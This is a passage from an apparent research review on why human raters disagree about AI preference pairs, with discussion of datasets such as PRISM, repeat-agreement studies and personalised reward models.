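Because the same people used both formats, the study also shows how consistent each rater was across them. Raters gave the same verdict in both formats 60 percent of the time, barely more than the 59 percent agreement between two people comparing the responses directly. But many of the mismatches were cases where a rater gave two responses equal scores and later preferred one of them. Raters reversed their preference across formats on 12 percent of items, while two raters preferred opposite responses on 19 percent in direct comparisons and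 14 percent in separate scores. This suggests that raters' preferences are somewhat stable, but it doesn't measure how often they would give the same answer to the same question, because the question changed between the two judgements.

Across HelpSteer2's pairs, the correlation between the direct preference and the difference in helpfulness scores is 0.90, compared with 0.55 in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. Much of the gap is probably because HelpSteer2's raters gave the preference and the scores in one sitting, when they could easily make them consistent, and because its figure uses judgements averaged over several people.

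### Finding the contested pairs

Data with several raters per pair can show which pairs are contested and by how much, whatever the cause of the disagreement. More votes make the estimate more precise. If a pool of raters is evenly divided on a pair, the share of votes for one response has a standard error of 25 percentage points with four raters, 16 with ten and 10 with twenty-five.

Four votes give a poor estimate of how divided raters are on an individual pair. If 70 percent of the rater pool prefers one response, four randomly chosen raters will be unanimous about a quarter of the time. If 95 percent prefers it, at least one of the four will dissent about 19 percent of the time. With more raters, some of the pairs that count as diverging in MultiPref would look nearly unanimous, and some of the unanimous ones would look contested.

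The most detailed votes come from Infinity-Chat, a dataset of open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 judgements, with 25 people judging each item. Some judgements were scores for single responses, and the rest were choices between two. The votes ranged from near-consensus to an almost even split, and disagreement was high on average, which is unsurprising because the researchers selected requests with no single right answer. Even with 25 raters, a vote of 13 to 12 is compatible with anywhere from about a third to 70 percent of the wider pool of raters preferring the first response.

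Averages over a whole dataset are much more precise. MultiPref has more than 10,000 pairs, so the standard error on its 39 percent is about half a percentage point. Four votes per pair are also enough to estimate how much disagreement varies between pairs, if the raters choose independently.

Extra raters cost money that a developer could spend on new pairs. Li and colleagues trained AI judges to predict how a population would vote, and got better results from 50,000 pairs with one label each than from 5,000 pairs with ten. The comparison is imperfect because they used a different training method for each dataset and the labels came from a model. A cheaper compromise is to collect a few votes on every pair and add more raters only where those votes are divided.

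## PRISM and other datasets that record who gave each judgement

A rater who likes short responses tends to pick them in pair after pair. If a dataset attaches an anonymous ID to each judgement, researchers can look for such habits even if nobody judged the same pair twice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes these IDs for judgements from 1,500 people born in 75 countries.

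### How PRISM works

Each participant in PRISM first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. Most then held six conversations with models: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something that people in their community would disagree about. The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four of the 21 models replied. They rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two replies per turn for the participant to rate. Participants received no guidelines about what makes a good reply. The task took 70 minutes on average. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

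PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and rated the replies they received, so two people rarely judged the same pair. Kirk and colleagues did not design the dataset to have several raters per pair, and researchers cannot calculate an ordinary agreement rate from it. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that the original data were unsuitable for a method that needs several people to judge the same prompts. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that most labels in Community Alignment also come from the person who wrote the prompt.

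### Fourteen people ask whether God exists

Some participants happened to write almost identical opening prompts. Kirk and colleagues found 154 groups of these, containing about 560 of the 8,011 opening prompts. The three largest groups are greetings such as "Hello". In another, 14 people asked "Does God exist?". Seven were religious and seven were not, and the group included people from every region in the study. Kirk and colleagues mention this group when they conclude that differences in preference "persist even when dialogue context is fixed".

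However, these 14 people did not rate the same replies. The groups match only on prompts, and each person received replies from a random selection of models. If a believer gave one reply 80 points and an atheist gave another 30, the gap may be due to differences between the replies.

In a stricter comparison in an appendix to the paper, the replies must also be nearly identical. There are 124 such sets, with an average gap of 36 points between the highest and lowest scores. In one set, two participants asked which religion is best and received almost the same refusal to answer, which one scored 67 and the other 90. There are also 40 sets in which different people rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt, with an average gap of 35 points. Three people who asked whether God exists received the one-word reply "yes", which they scored 71, 17 and 17. Gaps were much smaller in the few cases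 where one participant happened to score the same reply twice.

These scores are for single replies, so, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, a generous rater and a harsh one can give very different scores but still prefer the same reply in a pair. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data why some people consistently give low scores. Those people may use the scale harshly, or they may come from communities whose preferences the models serve badly.

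Comparisons between groups of participants are also hard to interpret, because different groups may ask about different things. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models, PaLM 2 came four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B came seven places higher among participants in Africa. The rankings also changed with the type of conversation. The researchers give the example of men asking more often about aliens, a subject GPT-4 might handle badly. Men would then appear to dislike GPT-4 even if they had the same tastes as everyone else.

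PRISM also estimates that the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's favourite only 45 percent of the time when shown with three others chosen at random, and concludes that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the 45 percent figure is weak evidence for it. People with identical tastes could produce the same figure if the best model varied from prompt to prompt, or if their choices were noisy.

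### What a rater's other choices reveal

The value of rater IDs is easiest to see when all raters judge the same pairs. The log odds that rater *i* picks response A in pair *j* can then be written as

$$m_j + b_i x_j + d_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the score gap for an average rater, *x* is how much shorter A is than B, and *b* is how much more this rater likes brevity than the average rater does. The last term, *d*, is a reaction specific to this rater and this pair, such as dislike of a joke that nobody else minds. We can estimate *m* from other raters' votes on the pair, and *b* from this rater's choices across many pairs.

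Suppose half the raters pick the shorter response 80 percent of the time and the other half pick the longer one 80 percent of the time. Two randomly drawn raters would agree on half the pairs, the same rate as if everyone were guessing. With rater IDs, a researcher can tell that they aren't guessing by looking at each rater's choices together. A typical rater in the first half picks the shorter response in 16 pairs out of 20. A rater indifferent to length would pick it 16 or more times in only about one of every 170 sets of 20 pairs.

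The researcher can also measure how much this taste contributes to disagreement. One rater favours the same length in two different pairs 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whereas two different raters do so 50 percent of the time. With 68 percent in place of repeat agreement, the earlier formula shows that taste accounts for 18 of the 50 points of disagreement, or 36 percent.

The other 64 percent of the disagreement remains unexplained. Raters who like brevity still pick the longer response in one pair out of five. These exceptions could be chance or fixed reactions to what those particular responses contain. Each rater judged each pair only once, so the data can't separate *d* from choice noise. Stable differences therefore account for at least 36 percent of the disagreement and possibly all of it. More raters and pairs would make the 36 percent estimate more precise, but separating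 *d* from choice noise would require the same raters to judge the same pairs again.

In PRISM, even a taste for brevity is hard to isolate. A participant who usually prefers the shorter reply may like brevity, may ask factual questions that need only a sentence, or may by chance have been given models that produce rambling replies. No other raters judged the same pair, so a researcher has to estimate from the text alone how the average rater would have judged it, and any error in that estimate can look like a personal taste.

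Such errors may not average out over a participant's conversations, because people return to their own interests. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and that women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did. After the opening turn, both replies also come from the model the participant rated highest, so earlier choices affect which pairs the person sees later.

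PRISM also gives raters little chance to show a preference for longer or shorter replies. The researchers instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attributed disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where responses could be much longer, to verbosity more often than to any other cause. A study of PRISM may therefore miss a difference between raters that matters a good deal in ordinary preference data.

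### Splitting variation between items, raters and chance

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical framework for dividing the variation in people's labels into the difficulty of the item, each rater's general tendencies, differences in how raters interpret particular items, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

One study used natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people labelled 500 items and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged whether the labels and explanations were valid, without knowing who had written them.

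In one analysis, the researchers modelled whether a judge accepted a label. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between particular combinations of labeller and judge, and 0.02 between labellers. Their logistic model implies a further variance of 3.29 for everything else. Differences between judges make up 21 percent of the model's total variance, differences between items 17 percent, and the remainder 58 percent. The model has no term for one judge's reaction to one item, so the remainder combines such reactions with chance.

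Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement on this task mostly reflects stable differences in interpretation. Four people are too few to be confident of this, since one unusually strict judge could produce most of the variance between judges. People also judged their own labels in 4 of the 16 combinations of labeller and judge, and they may have been more likely to accept those labels.

Whether the variance is greater between items or between raters also depends on how an error is defined. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between raters. Counting the labels that raters later rejected as their own errors instead gave a variance of 1.41 between raters and almost zero between items. The researchers warn that these components are hard to separate when there are few raters, few repeated judgements or little overlap in the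 items people judged.

This method needs some adjustment for preference pairs, because a rater who thinks both responses are poor still has to pick one, whereas a strict judge can reject every label. If the developer assigns the names A and B at random, a general tendency to pick A reflects only a habit of choosing by position. Lasting differences in taste appear instead in how strongly raters respond to features of the responses, which *b* represents in the formula above.

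Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found differences of this kind in how people rate offensive language. In one of their datasets, 262 people rated 1,500 comments, with about nine raters per comment. None of the recorded characteristics, such as age, gender and politics, reliably predicted how offensive a person found the comments overall. But hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

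An earlier analysis of the same dataset did find overall differences between groups. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their model allows each rater to have a different average. Each person in this dataset gave about 50 ratings. If one person is harsh throughout, an analysis that treats those ratings as independent may attribute the harshness to that person's age group.

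Demographic information is a poor substitute for rater IDs. Raj compared six demographic characteristics of PRISM participants with how each person used the rating scale. Only gender had a reliable association, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in people's baseline scores.

### How much it helps to know the rater

If raters have stable tastes, a reward model should predict a person's choices better when it has information about that person. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested this on PRISM in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They had a language model propose reasons for a participant's past choices, keep those that helped predict the participant's other choices, and write a short description of the participant's tastes.

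The PRISM pairs come from comparing the scores that a participant gave to replies in the same turn. Pairs with close scores were dropped, and of the rest, only those on which five AI judges disagreed were kept, so the results describe contested pairs rather than typical ones.

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark. Their model writes a description of the user and a scoring guide suited to the request before scoring the responses. In a preliminary test on a sample of PRISM, they also gave OpenAI's o3 model different kinds of information about the participant. The table shows how often each model picked the response the participant had scored higher.

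| Comparison on PRISM | Without information about the rater | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues: reward model with 8 billion parameters | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Ryan and colleagues: reward model with 70 billion parameters | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| Ryan and colleagues: AI judge with 70 billion parameters, given the person's past choices | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues: pooled Bradley–Terry model against P-GenRM, both with 8 billion parameters | 63.3% | 65.3% |
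| Zhang, Lin and colleagues: o3, given three kinds of information | 62.4% | 66.2% |

The two reward models in the first rows had already been trained on thousands of PRISM choices, and descriptions of individual tastes made no clear difference to their results. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The AI judge gained more but still did worse than the pooled reward model. Because the judge had no such training, a person's past choices may have given it information about what PRISM participants like in general as well as what that person likes. Giving it a stranger's past choices would have helped to separate the two effects.

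P-GenRM's two-point advantage over the pooled model is also ambiguous, because the two models differ in design and training. P-GenRM's accuracy rose to 68.1 percent when it averaged 16 evaluations and added 8 based on similar users. Some of that increase may come from averaging, which would make the model's evaluations less variable even if all users had the same preferences.

The o3 comparison is cleaner because the same model judged with and without the information. But one of the three kinds of information was what Zhang, Lin and colleagues call "choice attributes", which in PRISM are ratings that participants gave after a conversation to explain their choice of model. If these ratings came from the conversation being tested, o3 was given part of the answer. With only the participant's written instructions for how an AI should behave, taken from the earlier survey, its accuracy was 64.2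 percent.

Another test of P-GenRM gives better evidence of stable differences. Its accuracy was 65.3 percent when it used the person's own history and 57.7 percent when it used the histories of eight similar users instead. If everyone had the same tastes, other people's histories should have been about as useful. But the person's own history can include earlier turns of the same conversation, so part of its advantage may come from a shared topic or model.

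In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that knowing who the rater was did not help predict their choices. Their reward model scores responses using weights with a shared part and a personal part, so they can test the effect of removing the personal part. On PRISM, a participant's own weights predicted their new choices no better than another participant's weights did.

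Removing the personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point even for 200 people in Community Alignment with a median of 225 pairs each, so a lack of data may not fully explain why personal weights made so little difference. For newcomers, fitting personal weights to five choices gave 65.4 percent accuracy, compared with 66.6 percent for the shared weights alone.

To test whether their method could detect personal tastes, Eldagla and colleagues added artificial ones to the PRISM data. They divided users into two groups with opposite preferences, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method can therefore detect a strong, simple difference with as little data per person as PRISM provides. The researchers caution that real tastes may be weaker, or may take a form that their model can't represent.

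They also found a formatting error that had inflated the accuracy of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. Its published code formatted preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Correcting the error reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98 percent to 59 percent.

Knowing who the rater is helps more with predicting scores than with predicting choices. Raj reduced the error in predicted PRISM scores by 8.6 percent by adjusting for how each participant used the scale. Most of the improvement came from accounting for participants who generally give high or low scores. Accuracy at predicting which of two responses a participant preferred stayed at 68.3 percent, because raising or stretching all of one person's scores does not change their order.

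### Why a small gain is hard to interpret

If every rater had the same choice probability for a given pair, adding the rater's identity to a model that already predicted the average rater as well as possible would not improve its predictions. If adding it does improve predictions on new pairs, then raters differ in their choice probabilities, provided that the improvement doesn't come from differences in topic or in the models that replied.

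The size of the gain is much less informative. Suppose that on every pair, half the raters pick A 52 percent of the time and the other half pick it 48 percent of the time. Knowing which rater is choosing raises the best possible accuracy from 50 to 52 percent, but stable differences between raters account for less than 0.2 percent of the disagreement, and choice noise accounts for the rest.

Now suppose that 60 percent of raters always pick A and the other 40 percent pick it 55 percent of the time. The best prediction for every rater is A, so knowing who the rater is doesn't improve accuracy. Two different raters agree 70 percent of the time, while the same rater makes the same choice twice 80 percent of the time, so stable differences between raters account for a third of the disagreement.

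A developer could detect the difference in this second case by checking predicted probabilities instead of predicted winners. A model that is given the rater's identity can assign high probabilities to its predicted winners for the first group and lower ones for the second. Raj's adjustments had a similar effect on PRISM. They reduced the average Bradley–Terry penalty on new pairs by 5.7 percent without changing accuracy, and a minority of participants accounted for most of that improvement.

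Real models also have to learn a person's tastes from very few choices. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median PRISM participant supplied 22 pairs from five conversations. That count overstates the evidence, since one set of four scores can produce six pairs. Data on other pairs would also not help a model predict a reaction that is peculiar to one rater and one pair, even if that reaction is stable.

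## Studies in which the same rater judged the same material twice

Researchers rarely collect the repeated judgements needed to separate a rater's fixed reactions from chance. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that report how consistently people repeated their own labels.

### Seventy-five choices, three days apart

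*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember their users, includes a small test of this kind on preference pairs. Its 87 participants supplied recent queries from their own ChatGPT accounts and a profile of their habits and tastes. A model answered each query twice, once with details about the person and once without. Participants said which answer they would rather receive and whether it was much or slightly better, or marked the two as about the same.

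Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 cases (68 percent), including 34 of the 46 where their first preference was strong (73.9 percent) and 17 of the 29 where it was slight (58.6 percent).

If the 75 repeats were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because only ten people made the repeats, and some people are probably more consistent than others. A correlation of 0.1 between one person's repeats would raise the margin to about 14 points. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it is less than 1.5 standard errors. The result for slight preferences is also compatible with random choice.

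The paper counts participants as having changed sides if they preferred one response at first and later marked the two as about the same. It does not report how often this happened. If 8 of the 24 changes were of this kind, only 16 were switches from one response to the other. Leaving out those 8, as Stiennon and colleagues did with ties, would raise repeat agreement to 76 percent.

The choice of which pairs to repeat probably has the opposite effect. None of the 75 repeated pairs was first marked as a tie, although participants marked ties on 18 percent of pairs in the main dataset. Strong preferences make up 61 percent of the repeats but about 43 percent of the stated preferences in the main dataset. If the repeats had matched the main dataset's mix, repeat agreement would have been about 65 percent.

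Taken at face value, 68 percent self-agreement could mean that participants pick their favoured response 80 percent of the time on every pair, or that they have fixed preferences on 36 percent of pairs and choose at random on the rest. As with agreement between two raters, we can't tell which from the average.

Repeat agreement also doesn't set an upper limit on a model's accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its reward model's accuracy of 72.8 percent on strong preferences as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9 percent. But a model that always predicted each person's usual choice wouldn't vary as the person does, so by the same reasoning as for two raters, its accuracy could be anywhere from 74 to 85 percent.

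### Why another dataset's agreement rate cannot be subtracted

The difference between repeat agreement and the agreement rate measures stable differences between raters, but combining the 68 percent repeat agreement with a published agreement rate is unreliable. With the 62 percent from *Safe RLHF*, stable differences would account for 6 of the 38 points of disagreement, or 16 percent. With the 73 percent that Stiennon and colleagues report, the difference is minus 5 points, but it represents a variance, which cannot be negative.

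The two rates can't be compared directly, because they come from different people judging different pairs. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to apply a shared standard, whereas participants in the memory study were asked only what they would like to receive. The memory study also used only 15 of the 100 candidate pairs screened for each participant, those in which personal details made the most substantial difference. These pairs could be easier to judge than average because the responses differ more, or harder because both are good answers of different kinds.

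The memory study can't provide its own agreement rate either, because each participant judged answers to their own queries, written with their own personal details. A stranger could say which answer seemed to suit that participant better, but that differs from saying which answer the stranger would like to receive.

### Both rates on the same items

Abercrombie and colleagues measured both rates on the same material, though for labels instead of preferences. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 texts, 50 for each of four tasks, and labelled them again two weeks later. They decided whether a comment was offensive; whether a text was positive, negative or objective; how one statement related to another (entailment); and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). The last column uses the earlier formula, which also works with more than two labels.

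| Task | Agreement between two raters | Repeat agreement | Share of disagreement due to stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

On these texts, raters disagreed with themselves more than three-quarters as often as they disagreed with one another. A few careless raters can't explain this, because all 16 had similar repeat agreement, from 67.5 to 81.5 percent. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had reported almost the same repeat agreement, 74.5 percent, for hate speech labels.

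The 23 percent is not a reliable estimate for preference pairs, because the researchers deliberately chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, and 14 of the 30 people who started did not finish both rounds. The shares for individual tasks are also imprecise, since each task had only 50 texts. Still, entailment had the largest share, although the researchers had expected judgements about language to be less subjective than those about offence and sentiment. Chew and colleagues also found signs of stable differences in interpretation on that task.

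*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to preference data because its raters judged pairs of AI responses, though they rated how similar the two responses were, from 1 to 5, rather than which was better. Each of the 90 pairs was rated by three of the eight participants. Two people's ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other 78 percent of the time. When raters saw a pair again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order, all 24 of their new ratings were within one point of the old ones.

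With only 24 repeats, the true rate could be as low as about 88 percent, but that is still above 78 percent. People therefore seem to differ consistently in how they judge similarity, though some of the difference may come just from how they use the scale.

None of these studies measured both how often raters agreed with each other and how often they repeated their own choices when comparing the same pairs. More than half of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found are about machine translation, mostly people's judgements of translation quality. Comparing two translations of a sentence is much like comparing two responses to a prompt, so machine translation research is a natural place to look for both figures.

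### Estimating what a rater would usually say

Researchers can also use repeated judgements to correct a dataset for choice noise. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a rater's *primary label* as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. The paper uses repeated questions to estimate how often a rater's label differs from their primary label. For datasets without repeats, it approximates that rate from patterns in which raters gave which labels to which items.

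Gordon and colleagues then score a model against each rater's estimated primary label instead of one majority label per item. The scores can be very different. On a standard test for detecting toxic comments, developers had reported scores of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gordon and colleagues estimate that even a model matching every majority label would score only 0.73 against individual raters' primary labels.

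The figures for offensive language in the table show how such a correction works. If every label has the same chance of departing from the rater's primary label, a repeat agreement of 74.4 percent implies that this chance is 15 percent. For two raters to agree 68.3 percent of the time despite this noise, their primary labels must match on 87.5 percent of texts. If raters always gave their primary labels, they would still disagree on 12.5 percent of texts, which is 39 percent of the observed disagreement of 31.7 percent.

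The 39 percent is an estimate of how often raters' usual answers differ. It is twice the 19 percent in the table, which measures the extra disagreement from asking a different person instead of the same person again. The table's figure is lower because noise hides some real differences. Two raters whose usual answers are opposite will appear to agree whenever just one of them departs from their usual answer. The 39 percent may matter more to a developer deciding whether to train separate models for different users, but unlike the 19 percent, it depends on the assumption that all labels are equally noisy.

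### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

One reason people may give inconsistent answers is that they have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had only the *non-attitudes* described earlier.

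Other people form an opinion only when someone asks. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Paul Slovic, call such an opinion a *constructed preference*. On one account, a person holds several relevant considerations and answers according to whichever comes to mind. A rater might favour a cautious answer about medication when thinking of safety, and a direct one when thinking of convenience. If safety comes to mind 70 percent of the time, the rater's personal choice probability for the cautious answer is 0.7, and their choices will match on 58 percent of repeats.

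With enough repeats, a developer could tell this person from a rater who has no preference and tosses a coin. But someone whose considerations are evenly balanced would show the same pattern of choices as the coin-tosser. To tell those two apart, the developer would need the "no preference" button described earlier, or a change in wording that brings one consideration to mind.

### Conflicting scores in PRISM

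Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in PRISM's 1-to-100 scores. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar items. In 136 of these, or 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points. But they also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine.

The paper's appendix suggests that those two figures differ because they come from different sets of pairs. It describes a pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 55 percent differed by at least 15 points, and mentions 1,396 participants with at least one pair to test. Each pair belongs to one participant, so 683 pairs could not cover that many people, and the median must come from the larger pool.

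The larger pool probably consists mostly of different replies to the same prompt. It contains about 31 pairs per participant, far more than people could have produced by repeating their own prompts. A typical PRISM participant started six conversations and scored up to four replies to each opening prompt. Four replies make six pairs, so six conversations would yield up to 36. If the pairs come from these replies, a gap of 15 points usually means that the participant liked one reply better than another, which is what PRISM was designed to record. In that case, the 56 percent would not measure whether people repeat their judgements.

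The 20 percent figure is more relevant, but it still combines different kinds of cases. Only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs had the same reply, and both copies came from the same model in only 44 of those. In these 44 pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues examined closely, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which would account for three of the 44 pairs.

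The researchers sorted the 44 pairs by likely cause. They classed 25 (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 (32 percent) as constructed preferences and 4 (9 percent) as measurement errors, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. They judged the remaining pair to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

The 57 percent is a share of only the 44 pairs, which the researchers chose because the scores conflicted. They acknowledge that the analysis can't show how common non-attitudes are. If PRISM contained 400 exact repeats, for instance, the 25 non-attitudes would be 6 percent of them. A low share would fit Kirk and colleagues' finding that gaps were much smaller when one participant scored the same reply twice.

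The causes are also uncertain because the researchers inferred them from the text. If they could not think of a reason to care about a reply, as with a greeting, they treated conflicting scores as a non-attitude. Abercrombie and colleagues had two researchers make similar judgments, labelling items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. Kappa between the two researchers ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and their labels did not predict how consistent raters had been.

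Some of the 44 pairs may be judgements made at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model, which could be identical. Several of the examples come from the middle of a conversation. One is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which a participant is unlikely to have typed twice. This participant may have seen two copies of the same reply side by side and scored them 100 and 50, perhaps because they thought they had to pick a winner. That wouldn't show that their opinion changed over time.

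### Changed scores and changed choices

A participant's scores can change without changing which reply they prefer. Suppose a participant scores two replies 87 and 70 in the morning, and 54 and 40 in the afternoon. Both scores have fallen by at least 30 points, but the participant still prefers the first reply. If the scores are instead 52 and 50 in the morning, and 50 and 52 in the afternoon, each has moved by only two points, but the preference has reversed. PRISM's slider also hid the number, so participants couldn't deliberately reproduce an exact score.

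The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, PluriHarms, is further from preference data. Its raters scored how harmful a request to an AI model would be, from 0 to 100. No request appeared twice, so the researchers picked seven pairs of similar requests and found that scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, or 36 percent.

Many of those differences are reasonable. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, which the appendix counts as consistent.

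The other three pairs, which made the same request in different words, are a better test. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. In one pair, both requests asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. On average, raters scored the first version 15 points higher, so part of the difference was a shared reaction to the wording. In another pair, about finding security flaws in software, the average scores were almost the same, but 22 percent of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Some scored the first version higher and others the second, which looks more like individual variation. Without exact repeats, we can't tell how much of that variation comes from the wording and how much would have occurred anyway.

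### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that their inconsistent raters were not paying attention. They reply that raters who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies with content and wording. This shows that inattention is not the whole explanation, but a rater can pass every check and still click carelessly on a dull greeting. Boredom would also produce more inconsistency on trivial content, which is the pattern the researchers attribute to non-attitudes.

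Another objection is that statisticians can already handle inconsistent raters by extending the Bradley–Terry model with terms for each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data, but argue that a single noise term would obscure differences that matter in practice. A developer should discard answers that reflect non-attitudes, reword questions that lead raters to construct preferences, and fix the form if it causes errors.

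The objection is right when the goal is to measure how much disagreement comes from stable differences, since an answer that changes from one occasion to the next counts as choice noise whatever the cause. The reply is stronger when the developer has to decide what to do about the noise. Nobody has a preference on "Hello", so collecting more labels on it will not reveal one.

They also argue that inconsistency biases the results as well as making them noisier. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and excluding the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. But they measured consistency here by comparing the spread of a rater's scores on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread across randomly chosen prompts, not by using repeats. By this measure, someone who scores every privacy request 90 appears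 consistent and someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones appears inconsistent. The raters who gave higher scores may therefore just be making fewer distinctions within each theme.

Cost is a weaker objection to repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each for $5,000 in total, and 500 repeats add $250. Those repeats would be enough to estimate repeat agreement to within about four percentage points. To calculate the share of disagreement due to stable differences between raters, the developer would also need a second rater to judge those 500 items, for another $250.

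### Memory, fatigue and changed minds

Memory can inflate repeat agreement. Among the papers reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues that report the interval between ratings, most asked people again in the same session, when memory is freshest. Even three days may not be long enough for people to forget an answer about their own lives. If participants in the memory study remembered and repeated a fifth of their earlier choices, the rest would need to match only 60 percent of the time to produce the overall 68 percent agreement.

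Fatigue, by contrast, lowers repeat agreement. If a developer puts all repeats at the end of a long session, tired raters will contradict their earlier answers more often. Repeat agreement will then be too low compared with the agreement between different raters over the whole session, and stable differences between raters will look smaller than they are. Scattering the repeats through the session reduces this problem.

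People also change their minds for good reasons. One participant in the memory study had asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. By the second judgement, three days after the first, the deadline may have passed, and the participant might no longer care which schedule was more convenient. If they chose differently for that reason, the change would not be careless or random.

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries between segments were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low agreement. In two of the myths, the same labels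 tended to reappear one step earlier or later, which suggests that the expert's interpretation had shifted, rather than that the expert was guessing. The study covers only one person reading unusual texts, but it shows that a careful expert can have low repeat agreement.

In two studies in the review by Abercrombie and colleagues, raters became less consistent as the interval between judgments grew, from minutes to days in one study and from a week to a month in the other. Fading memory and changing opinions would each produce this result, but their effects should differ over a longer period. If raters are only forgetting their earlier answers, repeat agreement should level off once they have forgotten them. If their opinions are changing, it should keep falling, possibly to the rate of agreement between different raters.

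## Reward models trained with and without contested pairs

Repeated judgements are scarce, but several datasets have a few votes on each pair. Researchers use these datasets to train one reward model on all the pairs and another after either removing the *contested* pairs, on which raters disagreed, or replacing each pair's votes with the majority choice. If disagreement were just labelling error, the second model should be better.

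### What labelling error would predict

In the earlier example, every pair has a right answer and each rater misses it 16 percent of the time. A developer who collects three votes per pair and keeps the majority choice cuts the error rate from 16 to 7 percent. Keeping only unanimous pairs cuts it to below 1 percent but discards 40 percent of the pairs.

When raters split two to one, two opposing votes cancel out, so the majority is right 84 percent of the time, exactly as often as a single rater. Even if all disagreement is error, a developer who discards these pairs loses labels as reliable as the single votes in most preference datasets. Filtering therefore helps only if the gain from cleaner labels exceeds the loss from having fewer pairs.

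Keeping only pairs on which all three raters agree also exaggerates preferences. If each rater picks A with probability 0.73, the true Bradley–Terry gap is 1. Among unanimous trios, 95 percent choose A, which implies a gap of 3. This filter triples every gap, so with unlimited data the model would rank responses correctly but be far too confident. Majority voting exaggerates less, raising 0.73 to 0.82 and the gap to about 1.5.

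### Summaries and simulated walkers

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran an early version of the test on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. They took pairs with more than one vote and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement and one drawn at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly drawn pairs.

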